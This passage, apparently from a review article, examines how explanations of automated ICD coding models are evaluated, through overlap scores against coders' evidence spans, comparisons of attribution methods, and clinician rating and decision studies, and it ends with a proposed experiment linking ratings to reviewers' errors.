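That kind of disagreement affects the scoring too. Suppose a note mentions "acute kidney injury" in the account of the hospital stay and again in the list of diagnoses. The coder marks only the first mention. A method highlights "kidney injury" in the first mention, all three words of the second, and the word "creatinine". F1 combines the share of highlighted items that are correct (precision) with the share of marked items that the method found (recall):

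> F1 = 2 × matches / (highlighted + marked)

Cheng and colleagues use four versions. They count either single tokens (words or pieces of words) or whole spans, and they either require the right position or compare only the text. In the example, counting repeated text once in the position-independent versions, the same highlights score anywhere from 0 to 0.86:

| Measure | Highlighted | Marked | Matches | F1 |
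|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.44 |
| Exact span | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Position-independent token | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.86 |
| Position-independent span | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

Ignoring position is fairer when coders marked only one of several good passages, but it can give credit for the wrong meaning, since "hr" counts as a match whether it stands for "hour" or "heart rate".

Exact span matching is stricter than a clinician would be. In a sample of 50 outputs, a model trained on the spans exactly matched 30 of 33 one-word spans but only 3 of 17 longer ones. For "peptic ulcer disease", it returned only "peptic". A physician reading a fourteen-word snippet around "peptic" would see the rest of the diagnosis and probably accept the snippet.

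The first scores included CAML, the model whose attention snippets the physician rated in 2018. Cheng and colleagues trained it three times, and its attention reached an average token F1 of 21 percent. The standard deviation was 12 because one copy did much better than the others. The physician saw snippets from a single trained copy, and another copy might have received quite different marks.

### Ten methods, one architecture

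Edin and colleagues used MDACE to compare explanation methods more thoroughly. They trained one architecture, a transformer with a separate set of attention weights for each code, ten times from different random starting points. They scored each method against the inpatient team's spans in 61 discharge summaries. For each method, they chose the cut-off for highlighting a token that gave the best F1 on a separate set of marked notes.

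The table gives averages over the ten copies, with standard deviations for F1. It also includes comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better), the two standard tests of faithfulness.

| Method | Token F1 (%) | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttInGrad | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Attention × its gradient | 34.8 ± 5.0 | 0.77 | 0.28 |
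| Integrated gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Input × gradient | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT | 31.2 ± 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| Attention rollout | 3.1 ± 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Random scores | 0.4 ± 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

AttInGrad, the authors' own method, had the best overlap and comprehensiveness, but the three methods based purely on gradients had better sufficiency. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the network's layers, did badly on every measure.

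Attention scored five points higher than input × gradient on average, but its score varied by about that much between trained copies of the model. Someone who trained only one model could easily have found the opposite order. Rating studies normally use one trained model, so their results carry the same risk.

Edin and colleagues tried the slower perturbation methods on only one copy, where LIME had an F1 of 36.1 percent, occlusion 32.9 and KernelSHAP 21.5, compared with 38.3 for attention and 39.9 for AttInGrad. KernelSHAP's low score may be due largely to its cut-off. When every method returned its five highest-scoring tokens, KernelSHAP found 35.0 percent of the marked tokens, close to occlusion's 36.1 percent.

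### Why multiplying two scores helps

AttInGrad multiplies a token's attention weight by its input × gradient score:

> score of token n = αₙ × ‖xₙ ⊙ ∂f/∂xₙ‖

Here α is the attention weight for the code, x the list of numbers that represents the token, and f the model's output for the code. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and the double bars stand for the length of the resulting list, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Some invented scores show what the product does:

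| Token | Attention | Input × gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AKI" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| The comma after it | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.018 |
| "creatinine" | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.012 |

Attention alone would put the comma first, and input × gradient alone would put "creatinine" first. Only "AKI" scores well on both.

The paper's explanation starts from a known weakness of attention, that a large weight on a comma may really reflect the "AKI" next to it. Training doesn't control where the network stores such information, so the location can change each time someone retrains the model, which would explain why attention's scores vary so much. Input × gradient traces the influence back to the original tokens. The comma itself contributes little, so the product of its input and gradient is small.

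Their data support much of this account. Tokens without any letters or digits made up 32 percent of the test notes but only 6 percent of the marked evidence. The trained copies whose attention gave more weight to such tokens had lower overlap and comprehensiveness. When Edin and colleagues set the scores of these tokens to zero, attention's F1 rose from 36.5 to 40.2 percent and AttInGrad's from 41.5 to 42.4. This closed more than half of the gap between the two methods, and the authors don't know what accounts for the rest.

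Overlap scores hardly reveal another weakness of AttInGrad. Its score uses the length of a list of numbers, which is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a token raised or lowered the probability of the code. The paper's version of attention × gradient has the same weakness because it uses absolute values.

### Training the model instead of the method

An explanation can also look poor because the model itself relies on irrelevant words. Edin and colleagues tried three training methods meant to discourage this. One penalises large gradients, so that small changes to the input affect the output less. Another trains the model to predict correctly despite input noise chosen to be as harmful as possible. The third, token masking, trains the model to give the same predictions when about 90 percent of the input is hidden.

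None of them made the predicted codes less accurate, but the explanations improved only slightly. With token masking, AttInGrad's F1 rose from 41.5 to 41.9 percent, and on a larger set of 242 notes it rose from 41.5 to 42.2. The noise training didn't help on the smaller set.

The paper's main comparison is with a model trained on the coders' spans in 181 notes. Training pushed that model's attention weights toward the marked words, and its attention reached an F1 of 42.2 percent. AttInGrad with token masking came within half a point of this without training on any spans. Almost all of the improvement over ordinary attention came from AttInGrad. The approach still needed some marked notes to set the cut-off.

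The paper also reports much better sufficiency for its own combination, 0.18 against 0.42. But the two scores come from differently trained models, which makes comparing scores of this type unreliable.

Training on the marked spans raised attention's overlap with them by almost six points, but the overlap for input × gradient barely changed, from 31.6 to 32.0 percent. If the model had learned to rely on better evidence, both should have improved. Edin and colleagues suspect that the training mainly corrected the attention weights, not the reasons behind the predictions. If a method was trained on marked spans, a high overlap score may mean only that it has learned what coders tend to mark.

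### What an 80 percent hit rate means

Beckh and colleagues examined the same models with measures closer to what a reviewer needs, and got much more favourable results than an F1 of about 42 percent suggests. They took AttInGrad's highlights from two of the trained copies and sorted 586 cases by how well the highlights matched the coders' evidence. The better copy, which had been trained on the spans, highlighted at least one correct token in roughly 80 percent of the cases.

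Two of the authors then read the cases without any match. They judged that the highlights meant the same as the marked evidence, such as "obese" instead of "obesity", in 46 percent of these cases for the copy trained on the spans and 53 percent for the other copy. Counting these highlights as matches brings the better copy to nearly 90 percent.

That figure is probably too generous. The two authors had only basic medical knowledge and compared the words without their context, so "depression" in a family history would have counted as correct. One correct token was enough, so "acute" alone could count as a hit for "acute kidney injury". Beckh and colleagues also picked the copies with the best explanation scores. In Edin's results, AttInGrad overlapped with 64 percent of the marked spans, averaged over all ten copies trained on them. The difference is partly because one case can have several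 spans.

The highlights contained some extra words that a reviewer might not mind. One model marked "hypertension" in four places, more than the coder had. Other extra words are harder to judge. For shingles, a model highlighted both the diagnosis and the antiviral drug acyclovir, and for high blood pressure it highlighted "ACE", from the name of a type of drug. Overlap scores count these extra words as errors. A physician might find the mention of the drug reassuring, while a coder would want the diagnosis.

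Beckh and colleagues also found that models were more likely to have missed a code when they highlighted only a few words for it. A short highlight may look neat and convincing to a rater, so this pattern is worth checking in a rating study too.

### Code titles and coders' words

Coders mostly don't mark the words of a code's description, even though the word match with the description did so well in 2018. Beckh and colleagues calculated what share of each description's words appeared in the marked spans. The typical share was close to zero for most codes, but high for a few, such as snoring and pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart).

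This need not contradict the physician's acceptance of 48 of 100 snippets from the description match, because the two results weight codes differently. The calculation counts each code once, however common it is. Hypertension has 133 marked spans with eight different wordings, and a history of smoking has 20 spans with 19 wordings, but both count equally. A sample of predicted codes contains many more of the common codes, which are easier to search for.

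The calculation also penalises long descriptions. The official title of I10 is "Essential (primary) hypertension". A coder who marks "hypertension" covers only a third of its words, but that one word is enough for a search for the title to find the right place. "Former smoker" shares no words with "Personal history of nicotine dependence", so the search would fail. In 2018, Mullenbach and colleagues left out the cases where no phrase had any similarity to the description, which removed many such failures.

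The physician could also accept any passage that supported the code, including one that a coder had no reason to mark. The description match failed on 52 of its 100 codes, as one would expect if many descriptions use words that doctors don't. It would probably have scored lower on a sample with more rare codes. Neither Edin and colleagues nor Beckh and colleagues scored a description match against the marked spans, though it would be an easy and useful control.

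### Evidence found by a language model

*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, a 2025 preprint that appeared at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, introduced a newer collection, RD-IV-10, which uses MIMIC-IV and ICD-10. Its authors object that MDACE's coders assigned codes from scratch. Those codes often differ from the hospital's, which makes models trained on the hospital's codes look worse. For one model, 78 percent of the eight most confident predictions per admission matched the hospital's codes, but 55 percent matched MDACE's codes for the same admissions.

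For RD-IV-10, two medical graduates, rather than professional coders, received the hospital's codes for 150 discharge summaries and marked all the text that supported those codes. They marked about 36 spans per summary, averaging five tokens each. One annotator marked all 150 summaries, and the other marked evidence for some of the codes in 13 of them as a check. The token F1 between the two was only 53 percent.

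The paper compares three sources of evidence on 64 of the summaries. The scores are position-independent token F1:

| Source of the evidence | F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 37.3 |
| LLaMA-3.3, full version | 35.0 |
| Attention in PLM-ICD, a transformer | 8.8 |
| Attention in LAAT, a recurrent network | 7.2 |
| Attention in CAML | 6.5 |
| Terms already linked to the code in another dataset | 6.1 |

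The authors conclude that attention does not align with human explanations. The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion, because the attention methods had to return far too many tokens. The paper's main table gives the selection as the 200 tokens with the most attention. Its appendix shows the same scores for the top 10 percent of each text, and slightly lower ones, 5.9 to 8.5 percent, for 200 tokens. Either way, PLM-ICD's attention returned 120,777 tokens after the removal of repeats, while the annotators had marked 10,269. Even if those 120,777 had included every marked token, F1 would have been

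> 2 × 10,269 / (120,777 + 10,269) = 15.7 percent

The amount Gemini quoted was not fixed, and it returned only 18,935 tokens. These included 62 percent of the marked tokens, compared with 56 percent for PLM-ICD's attention, so nearly all of the gap comes from precision. In a separate test on the 50 most frequent codes, cutting the selection from 200 tokens to 50 roughly doubled attention's F1, from about 6 to 12 percent. Gemini was still well ahead, at 31 percent. The paper doesn't try fewer than 50 tokens, or tune the cut-off as Edin and colleagues did.

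Attention did better in the same paper's faithfulness tests. The share of correct codes among PLM-ICD's top eight fell from 69.8 to 63.1 percent when the model received only the 200 tokens with the most attention, and to 36.3 percent when it received everything except those tokens. The selected tokens therefore contained most of what the model needed, even though they matched the annotators' marks poorly.

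The researchers gave Gemini the note, the code and the code's description, and asked for passages related to the code. Like the 2018 description match, Gemini had no information about which model had proposed the code or why, so its evidence doesn't explain any of these models' predictions.

Overlap scores can also reward a language model for imitating the annotators. When the researchers added examples of the annotators' marks to the instructions for five common codes, Gemini's average F1 on the remaining notes rose from 41 to 60 percent. Some of this gain is legitimate, since the examples show how much text to quote. But the examples for Z79.01, long-term use of anticoagulants, include aspirin and clopidogrel, which act on platelets and have other ICD-10 codes. A model that learned to quote these drugs would score higher against these annotators, but a professional coder would rate it lower.

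Some systems tie the evidence more closely to the code. The researchers used Gemini's quotations to train a smaller model that labels words in the note with codes, so the highlight and the code come from the same output. This model matched the annotators' whole spans better than Gemini did (30.6 against 23.0 percent) but did worse on single tokens. Its F1 over all code assignments was close to PLM-ICD's (67.8 against 68.2 percent), but was well below it when rare codes counted as much as common ones (53.5 against 61.1 percent). *From Documents to Spans*, the 2026 system that writes its supporting passage before the code, takes a similar approach.

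*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* uses evidence spans marked by professional coders but reports no ratings of the models' evidence by coders or clinicians. It therefore doesn't show whether a coder would prefer Gemini's longer quotations to a short highlight from a well-tuned attribution method.

### When overlap can replace a rating

None of these studies collected blind ratings of the highlights it scored, so there is no direct evidence that overlap ranks methods in the same order as clinicians would. Overlap is still a reasonable substitute for clinician ratings in some decisions. Attention rollout's F1 of 3 percent is low enough to reject it without asking a physician. Overlap also suits routine checks during development, such as whether a new punctuation filter helps, provided that the model stays the same and every method highlights a similar number of words.

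It is much less suitable for comparing methods with similar scores. The 61 test notes provide 586 cases, nearly ten per note. If the correlation between cases from the same note were 0.2, they would carry about as much information as 215 independent cases. Retraining the model could also erase a difference of one or two points between methods.

The most serious gap in these studies is that they leave out false predictions. Coders mark evidence only for codes they consider correct, so a false prediction has no marked span to compare with its explanation. The studies do include codes that the model failed to predict, although a reviewer would never see an explanation for them. These made up 212 of the 586 cases for one of the copies that Beckh and colleagues examined. Edin and colleagues found that AttInGrad's F1 was 43.9 percent for codes the model had predicted and 35.7 percent for those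 it had missed. Missed codes are easy to leave out, but people are still needed to judge explanations for false predictions.

Overlap also can't replace a rating when the methods return different kinds of evidence. If one tends to find the stated diagnosis and another finds drugs and laboratory values, the score mostly reflects the coders' instructions. The same applies to methods trained on marked spans and to language models shown examples of them.

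A sensible approach is to use overlap to narrow many methods down to two or three, then have clinicians or coders rate those methods' explanations blind, with wrong codes in the sample. If the raters worked on MDACE's test notes, every snippet for a correct code would have both a rating and an overlap score. Researchers could then see how often raters accepted a snippet with no overlap, and whether the method they preferred also had the highest F1.

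## Whether explanations help clinicians do their work

A hospital would show reviewers an explanation to help them work faster or make fewer mistakes. Experiments that measure these benefits have so far been less encouraging than surveys and interviews about whether clinicians expect them.

### What clinicians say they prefer

Hou and Wang surveyed 32 American clinicians, including 25 nurses and three physicians, about a model that predicts death in hospital from admission notes. Each clinician saw one example of each of four types of explanation. LIME marked words that pointed toward death in one colour and words that pointed toward survival in another, while attention highlighted the top 30 percent of words in a single colour. A search returned the three most similar earlier patients, and GPT-4 wrote the three main reasons for and against the prediction. The clinicians rated how understandable,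 reasonable and useful each explanation was, then ranked all four.

Fifteen clinicians preferred the written reasons, 12 preferred LIME, and none put attention first. The clinicians found the written reasons concise and close to their own reasoning, and some thought they would help in talking to patients. They liked LIME because the shading showed which words mattered most, and 14 said the words it highlighted matched their own thinking. Twenty-one complained that attention highlighted words that had little to do with the outcome. One participant thought highlighting would suit hurried work and written reasons would suit calmer settings.

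The survey was not blind. Each example came with a description of how the method worked, and respondents could have identified the methods from their formats anyway, since a list of reasons looks different from a coloured note. Only the order was random. The rankings therefore reflect both the content of an explanation and its presentation.

Like the word match in 2018, GPT-4's winning explanations didn't explain the model. GPT-4 received the note and the predicted outcome, but no information about how the model had reached that prediction.

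Participants also estimated how much time their favourite method would save. Two thirds of those who chose the written reasons expected considerable or significant savings, as did three quarters of those who chose LIME. These were guesses, because participants made no decisions that anyone could time or check.

Haas and colleagues found a clearer favourite among the 15 cardiovascular professionals they interviewed. Twelve gave first place to SHAP, which showed laboratory values in a bar chart. Ten gave last place to Anchors, which offered a simple rule with two thresholds. The other method, counterfactuals, listed changes in the values that would lower the predicted risk.

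The participants' reasons are more informative than their ranking. Ten said the SHAP chart matched their clinical experience. Six at first misread the counterfactuals as measurements taken over time, and one cardiologist worried that a suggestion to raise haemoglobin might prompt an unnecessary transfusion. Many thought they learned nothing new from the Anchors rule.

Reviewers most need help when they or the model are wrong, but people tend to like explanations that confirm what they already think. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven of those interviewed wanted explanations that fit their way of thinking, while four valued plausible explanations that could either support or challenge their view. One senior doctor said that a plausible explanation would be a reason to think again. Doing so would improve the decision if the doctor had made a mistake, but could make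 it worse if the model was wrong.

### Decisions with and without an explanation

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare AI advice that includes the explanation with the same advice alone. If they compared it with no AI at all, they would attribute the effect of the advice to the explanation.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, from the University of Michigan, describes the largest experiment of this kind. The experiment involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician was to assess two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased.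 The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw explanations, which were heatmaps on the X-rays.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 percent. The table shows how it changed with each model, in percentage points:

| Model | Prediction alone (95% interval) | Prediction and heatmap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

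The heatmaps recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may or may not have helped. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

This result is a reason for caution about the earlier warfarin example, where a faithful but unconvincing snippet was supposed to make the reviewer doubt the code. The heatmaps were unconvincing in the same way. According to the University of Michigan account, they showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, yet most of the damage remained. A text snippet might work better, because anyone can see that "warfarin" isn't a diagnosis, while a bright patch over a bone takes more interpretation, but this is an untested guess.

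Explanations added little in a smaller imaging experiment too. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 percent without AI, 87.7 percent with its predictions, and 88.5 percent when they also saw a map of the influential parts of the image. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and it could have come from seeing the scans again, since the three conditions were always in that order.

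In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to each choose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors saw no advice for some patients. For others, they saw the doses that other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with the measurements that had influenced it most.

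The AI's suggestion shifted the doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what doctors chose without advice, and by 85 when the explanation was added. The average shift for the other drug was the same with or without the explanation, and the doctors took about 80 seconds per patient in every condition. Sepsis has no agreed correct dose, so the dose shifts measure how much the AI influenced the doctors, not whether they treated patients better.

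Two other studies had more favourable results. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations made participants more accurate, but all the advice they saw was correct, so an explanation that merely persuaded people to follow the AI would have looked just as successful. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested an insulin-dosing system that came with explanations. With its help, junior clinicians' doses became significantly more accurate and senior clinicians' doses hardly changed, but both groups became more confident.

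None of these experiments tested explanations of free text. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* comes closer, because its participants interpreted written radiology reports. Explanations made their final answers more accurate. In some tasks, the reader and the AI both gave a wrong answer at first, and the reader corrected theirs after seeing the AI's explanation for its wrong answer. So an explanation can make people reconsider rather than just agree with the AI. However, these readers had no medical training, and almost any pointer to the relevant passage might have helped them, whereas a physician or coder already knows what to look for.

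### Coders with suggested codes

Medical coders have taken part in several trials of AI assistance, but these mostly tested whole systems. In *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) had nine coders at a Chinese hospital work through the same ten records. The coders were seniors, juniors or interns, and each used one of three modes:

| Mode | What the coder had |
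|---|---|
| Manual | The record only |
| Simplified | The record and the suggested codes |
| Full | The suggested codes, a heatmap of the supporting text, a slider for the number of suggestions, and similar earlier records |

The heatmap came from label-wise attention, so it resembled the explanations that the physician rated in 2018. Coders in both AI modes needed 10 to 12 minutes per record, 30 to 40 percent less than those who worked manually. Coders with the full interface were more accurate than those with suggestions alone, but slightly slower. Gao and colleagues think the extra controls slowed them down.

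The gain in accuracy can't be attributed to highlighting, because the full mode added the heatmap, the slider and the similar records together, and any of them could have helped. In interviews afterwards, the coders praised the similar records and said they liked lowering the threshold to see more codes. The suggestions may also have differed between the two modes. According to the paper, the simplified mode left out the collaborative strategies at every stage of the system, including data preparation and model training.

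Differences between coders are another problem, because nine coders spread over three levels of experience and three modes leave only about one person for each combination. The paper reports that senior coders can improve from an F1 of 0.72 to more than 0.93 with the system, but each participant used only one mode. The comparison is therefore between different people, and one good or careless coder could change the difference a lot. The interns with the full interface did worse than the AI would have done alone, which suggests that they rejected good suggestions or added wrong codes.

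*Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) shows how much time code suggestions can save without any explanation. In the trial, 15 people with coding experience coded ten longer and ten shorter notes about digestive diseases. Nine coded the longer notes manually and the shorter ones with the suggestion tool, and six did the reverse.

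| Notes | Median time, manual | Median time, with tool | Accuracy, manual | Accuracy, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer (average 307 words) | 270 seconds | 121.5 seconds | 62% | 67% |
| Shorter (average 166 words) | 101.5 seconds | 119 seconds | 60% | 70% |

Chomutare and colleagues report a 46 percent time saving on the longer notes and no significant difference on the shorter ones. Accuracy improved on both, but not significantly. They conclude that the tool is most useful for long texts, which is plausible because a coder has more to read.

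But the same six people were faster both times, with the tool on the longer notes and without it on the shorter ones, so they may simply have been fast coders. If the tool saved the same share of time on both kinds of note, the four medians would fit a saving of about 27 percent, with the six people working about 1.6 times as fast as the other nine. The analysis also treated the 300 coded notes as independent, although only 15 people coded them. The tool probably saved time, but it is uncertain how much it saved and whether the saving depended on the length of the note.

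Suggestions don't always save time. Chomutare and colleagues cite an earlier Taiwanese tool that raised coders' median F1 from 0.83 to 0.92 but hardly reduced the time they took. A snippet would have to improve on these results, and because it also takes time to read, it will save time only if it spares the coder a longer search through the note.

### Ratings and performance from the same people

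If explanations that clinicians rated higher led to better work, researchers could rely on ratings, which cost much less than trials. Few studies have collected the data to check this. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only five studies that measured all of clinicians' performance, their decisions to accept or reject the AI's advice, and their attitudes.

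Nagendran and colleagues asked the 86 doctors in their study to rate how useful the explanations were. The average rating was 2.2 out of 5 among doctors in training and 2.0 among senior doctors. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed the explained suggestions, so the researchers doubt that self-reports are a valid way to assess explanations.

The finding is a good reason for caution, but following the AI isn't the same as benefiting from an explanation. One doctor might find an explanation useful because it justified the suggested dose, and another because it showed that the dose was wrong. They would give the same rating but act in opposite ways, which would weaken the correlation between ratings and following the AI even if both had judged the explanation correctly. Researchers could tell these cases apart by using a test with right and wrong answers.

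Coders provided both kinds of data in a much larger trial. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, followed ten certified coders at a Taiwanese hospital for 13 weeks. The coders rotated weekly between manual work and three AI models. They coded 10,688 discharge summaries and answered 1,947 short satisfaction surveys that appeared at random while they worked.

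| Model | F1 on the trial's records | Time saved | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedGPT-2 | 0.53 | Most | Second |
| BioMistral | 0.75 | Second | Highest |
| HAN | 0.22 | Least | Lowest |

All three models saved time compared with manual coding. The coders were most satisfied with BioMistral but worked fastest with PubMedGPT-2. Satisfaction increased with the accuracy of the suggestions, but speed did not. PubMedGPT-2 found only 42 percent of the correct codes, compared with 73 percent for BioMistral, so coders might have worked faster with it because they had fewer suggestions to check. This is a reason to report missed codes alongside time.

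HAN, the model whose interface highlighted key terms, came last on both measures. Its suggestions were also by far the worst, so this doesn't show that highlighting is useless. The coders weren't told which model they were using, but they could easily have recognized HAN by its highlights. To isolate the effect of highlighting, Dai and colleagues would have had to show BioMistral's suggestions with and without highlights.

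The share of summaries coded with AI rose from 37 percent in October to 91 percent in December, so the comparison partly reflects differences between months. A change in the coding system also ended the trial before the rotation was complete.

He and colleagues came closer to linking a blind rating with decisions. Three diabetes specialists compared an early version of the insulin explanations with the final one, without knowing which was which, and judged the final version more correct. The researchers then tested how the final system affected clinicians' decisions. They did not test the early version in the same way, so they could not see whether the better-rated explanations also led to better doses.

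None of these studies had people rate several explanation methods and then measured the same people's errors with each. It is therefore still unknown whether the better-rated explanation is also the more helpful one.

### When an explanation makes wrong advice convincing

Over-reliance means accepting advice that one should have rejected. An explanation can increase it by supplying a reason for a wrong answer, or just by making the system look competent. The same explanation can also help people accept correct advice, so overall accuracy may rise while they catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

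Suppose a reviewer either accepts or rejects each suggested code. If p is the share of suggestions that are correct, a the share of correct ones accepted, and r the share of wrong ones rejected, then

> share of right decisions = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here is an invented case in which explanations make reviewers more trusting:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct suggestions accepted (a) | 85% | 95% |
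| Wrong suggestions rejected (r) | 50% | 30% |
| Right decisions if 80% of suggestions are correct | 78% | 82% |
| Right decisions if 60% of suggestions are correct | 71% | 69% |

With the better model, the explanations raise accuracy by four points, even though reviewers accept seven in ten wrong codes instead of five in ten. With the weaker model, the same explanations lower accuracy. They raise accuracy only when the model is right more than two times in three. Coding models are usually more accurate on common codes than on rare ones, so the same explanations could help with common codes but do harm with rare ones. A wrong code can also do more harm than a missed one, for example if an insurer treats it as fraud, so even the four-point gain might not be worthwhile.

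In a study that Haas and colleagues describe, radiologists who saw heatmaps made more accurate diagnoses than those who saw only the model's output, but they overruled the model's mistakes less often. Reporting only their accuracy would have hidden this problem.

Wrong advice is hard to resist even without an explanation. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of a skin problem in which only 10 percent of 50 general practitioners disagreed with the AI when it was wrong. They also cite a test of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, where explanations did not help users resist deliberately bad recommendations. In a non-medical experiment, people moved further toward the AI's answer when it came with an explanation, and a poor explanation moved them as much as a good one. Perhaps having an explanation reassured them, and they paid little attention to its content.

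Experience may not correct the habit. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. In its experiments, participants chose whether to give a treatment and then saw the patients' outcomes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the AI had passed any tests, and they suspect that participants assumed it had. Coders may have even less chance to learn, because they find out about a wrong code only if an auditor or insurer questions it.

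### An experiment linking ratings to errors

Researchers could settle much of this by having the same coders rate snippets and make decisions. They would start with 180 codes suggested by one fixed model, each from a different note. Before the experiment, two other coders would read the notes and agree on which suggestions were wrong. Suppose 54 of the suggestions (30 percent) were wrong. A much larger share would make the participants unusually suspicious.

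Each participant would decide on 90 suggestions, accepting or rejecting each code with the full note one click away. Thirty would come with no snippet, 30 with a snippet from attention, and 30 with one from a rival method, such as AttInGrad. The study would randomly assign suggestions to these three conditions, separately for each participant. The code, note and model would be the same in all three conditions, so only the snippet would differ. All snippets would have the same length and layout.

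The main outcomes would be the share of wrong codes accepted, the share of correct codes rejected, and the time per decision. The computer would also record whether the participant opened the note, because a snippet that saves time by replacing a careful reading succeeds in a different way from one that leads the reader to the right paragraph.

Wrong codes determine how large the study has to be. Suppose participants accept 40 percent of them without a snippet and the researchers want to detect a fall to 30 percent. With the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, the standard formula for comparing two percentages gives

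> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 353

decisions on wrong codes in each condition. Each participant would see 27 wrong codes, nine per condition, so 40 participants would provide 360. At two minutes per decision, each would work for three hours. Differences between participants and between notes could raise or lower the number needed, and a pilot would help to estimate it.

Each participant would then rate the snippets for the 90 suggestions they hadn't seen, under the blind conditions described earlier. The decisions should come first, because rating snippets might teach people to read them more critically than they would at work. If the researchers balanced the two halves, 20 people would decide on each suggestion and another 20 would rate its snippets.

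Comparing individual snippets would be more informative than simply checking whether the higher-rated method also led to fewer errors, since with only two methods that could happen by chance. For each wrong code, the researchers would calculate how much a snippet raised or lowered acceptance compared with showing no snippet, then check whether highly rated snippets raised it more. If they did, the ratings would partly measure how well a snippet misleads clinicians. For correct codes, the same comparison would show whether highly rated snippets prevent needless rejections or save time.

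Accepting and rejecting suggestions is only part of a coder's job. A coder who trusts the snippets may stop reading the rest of the note and miss conditions the model never suggested. In a smaller second stage, participants could therefore code whole notes with one of the displays, and researchers could count the codes they left out.
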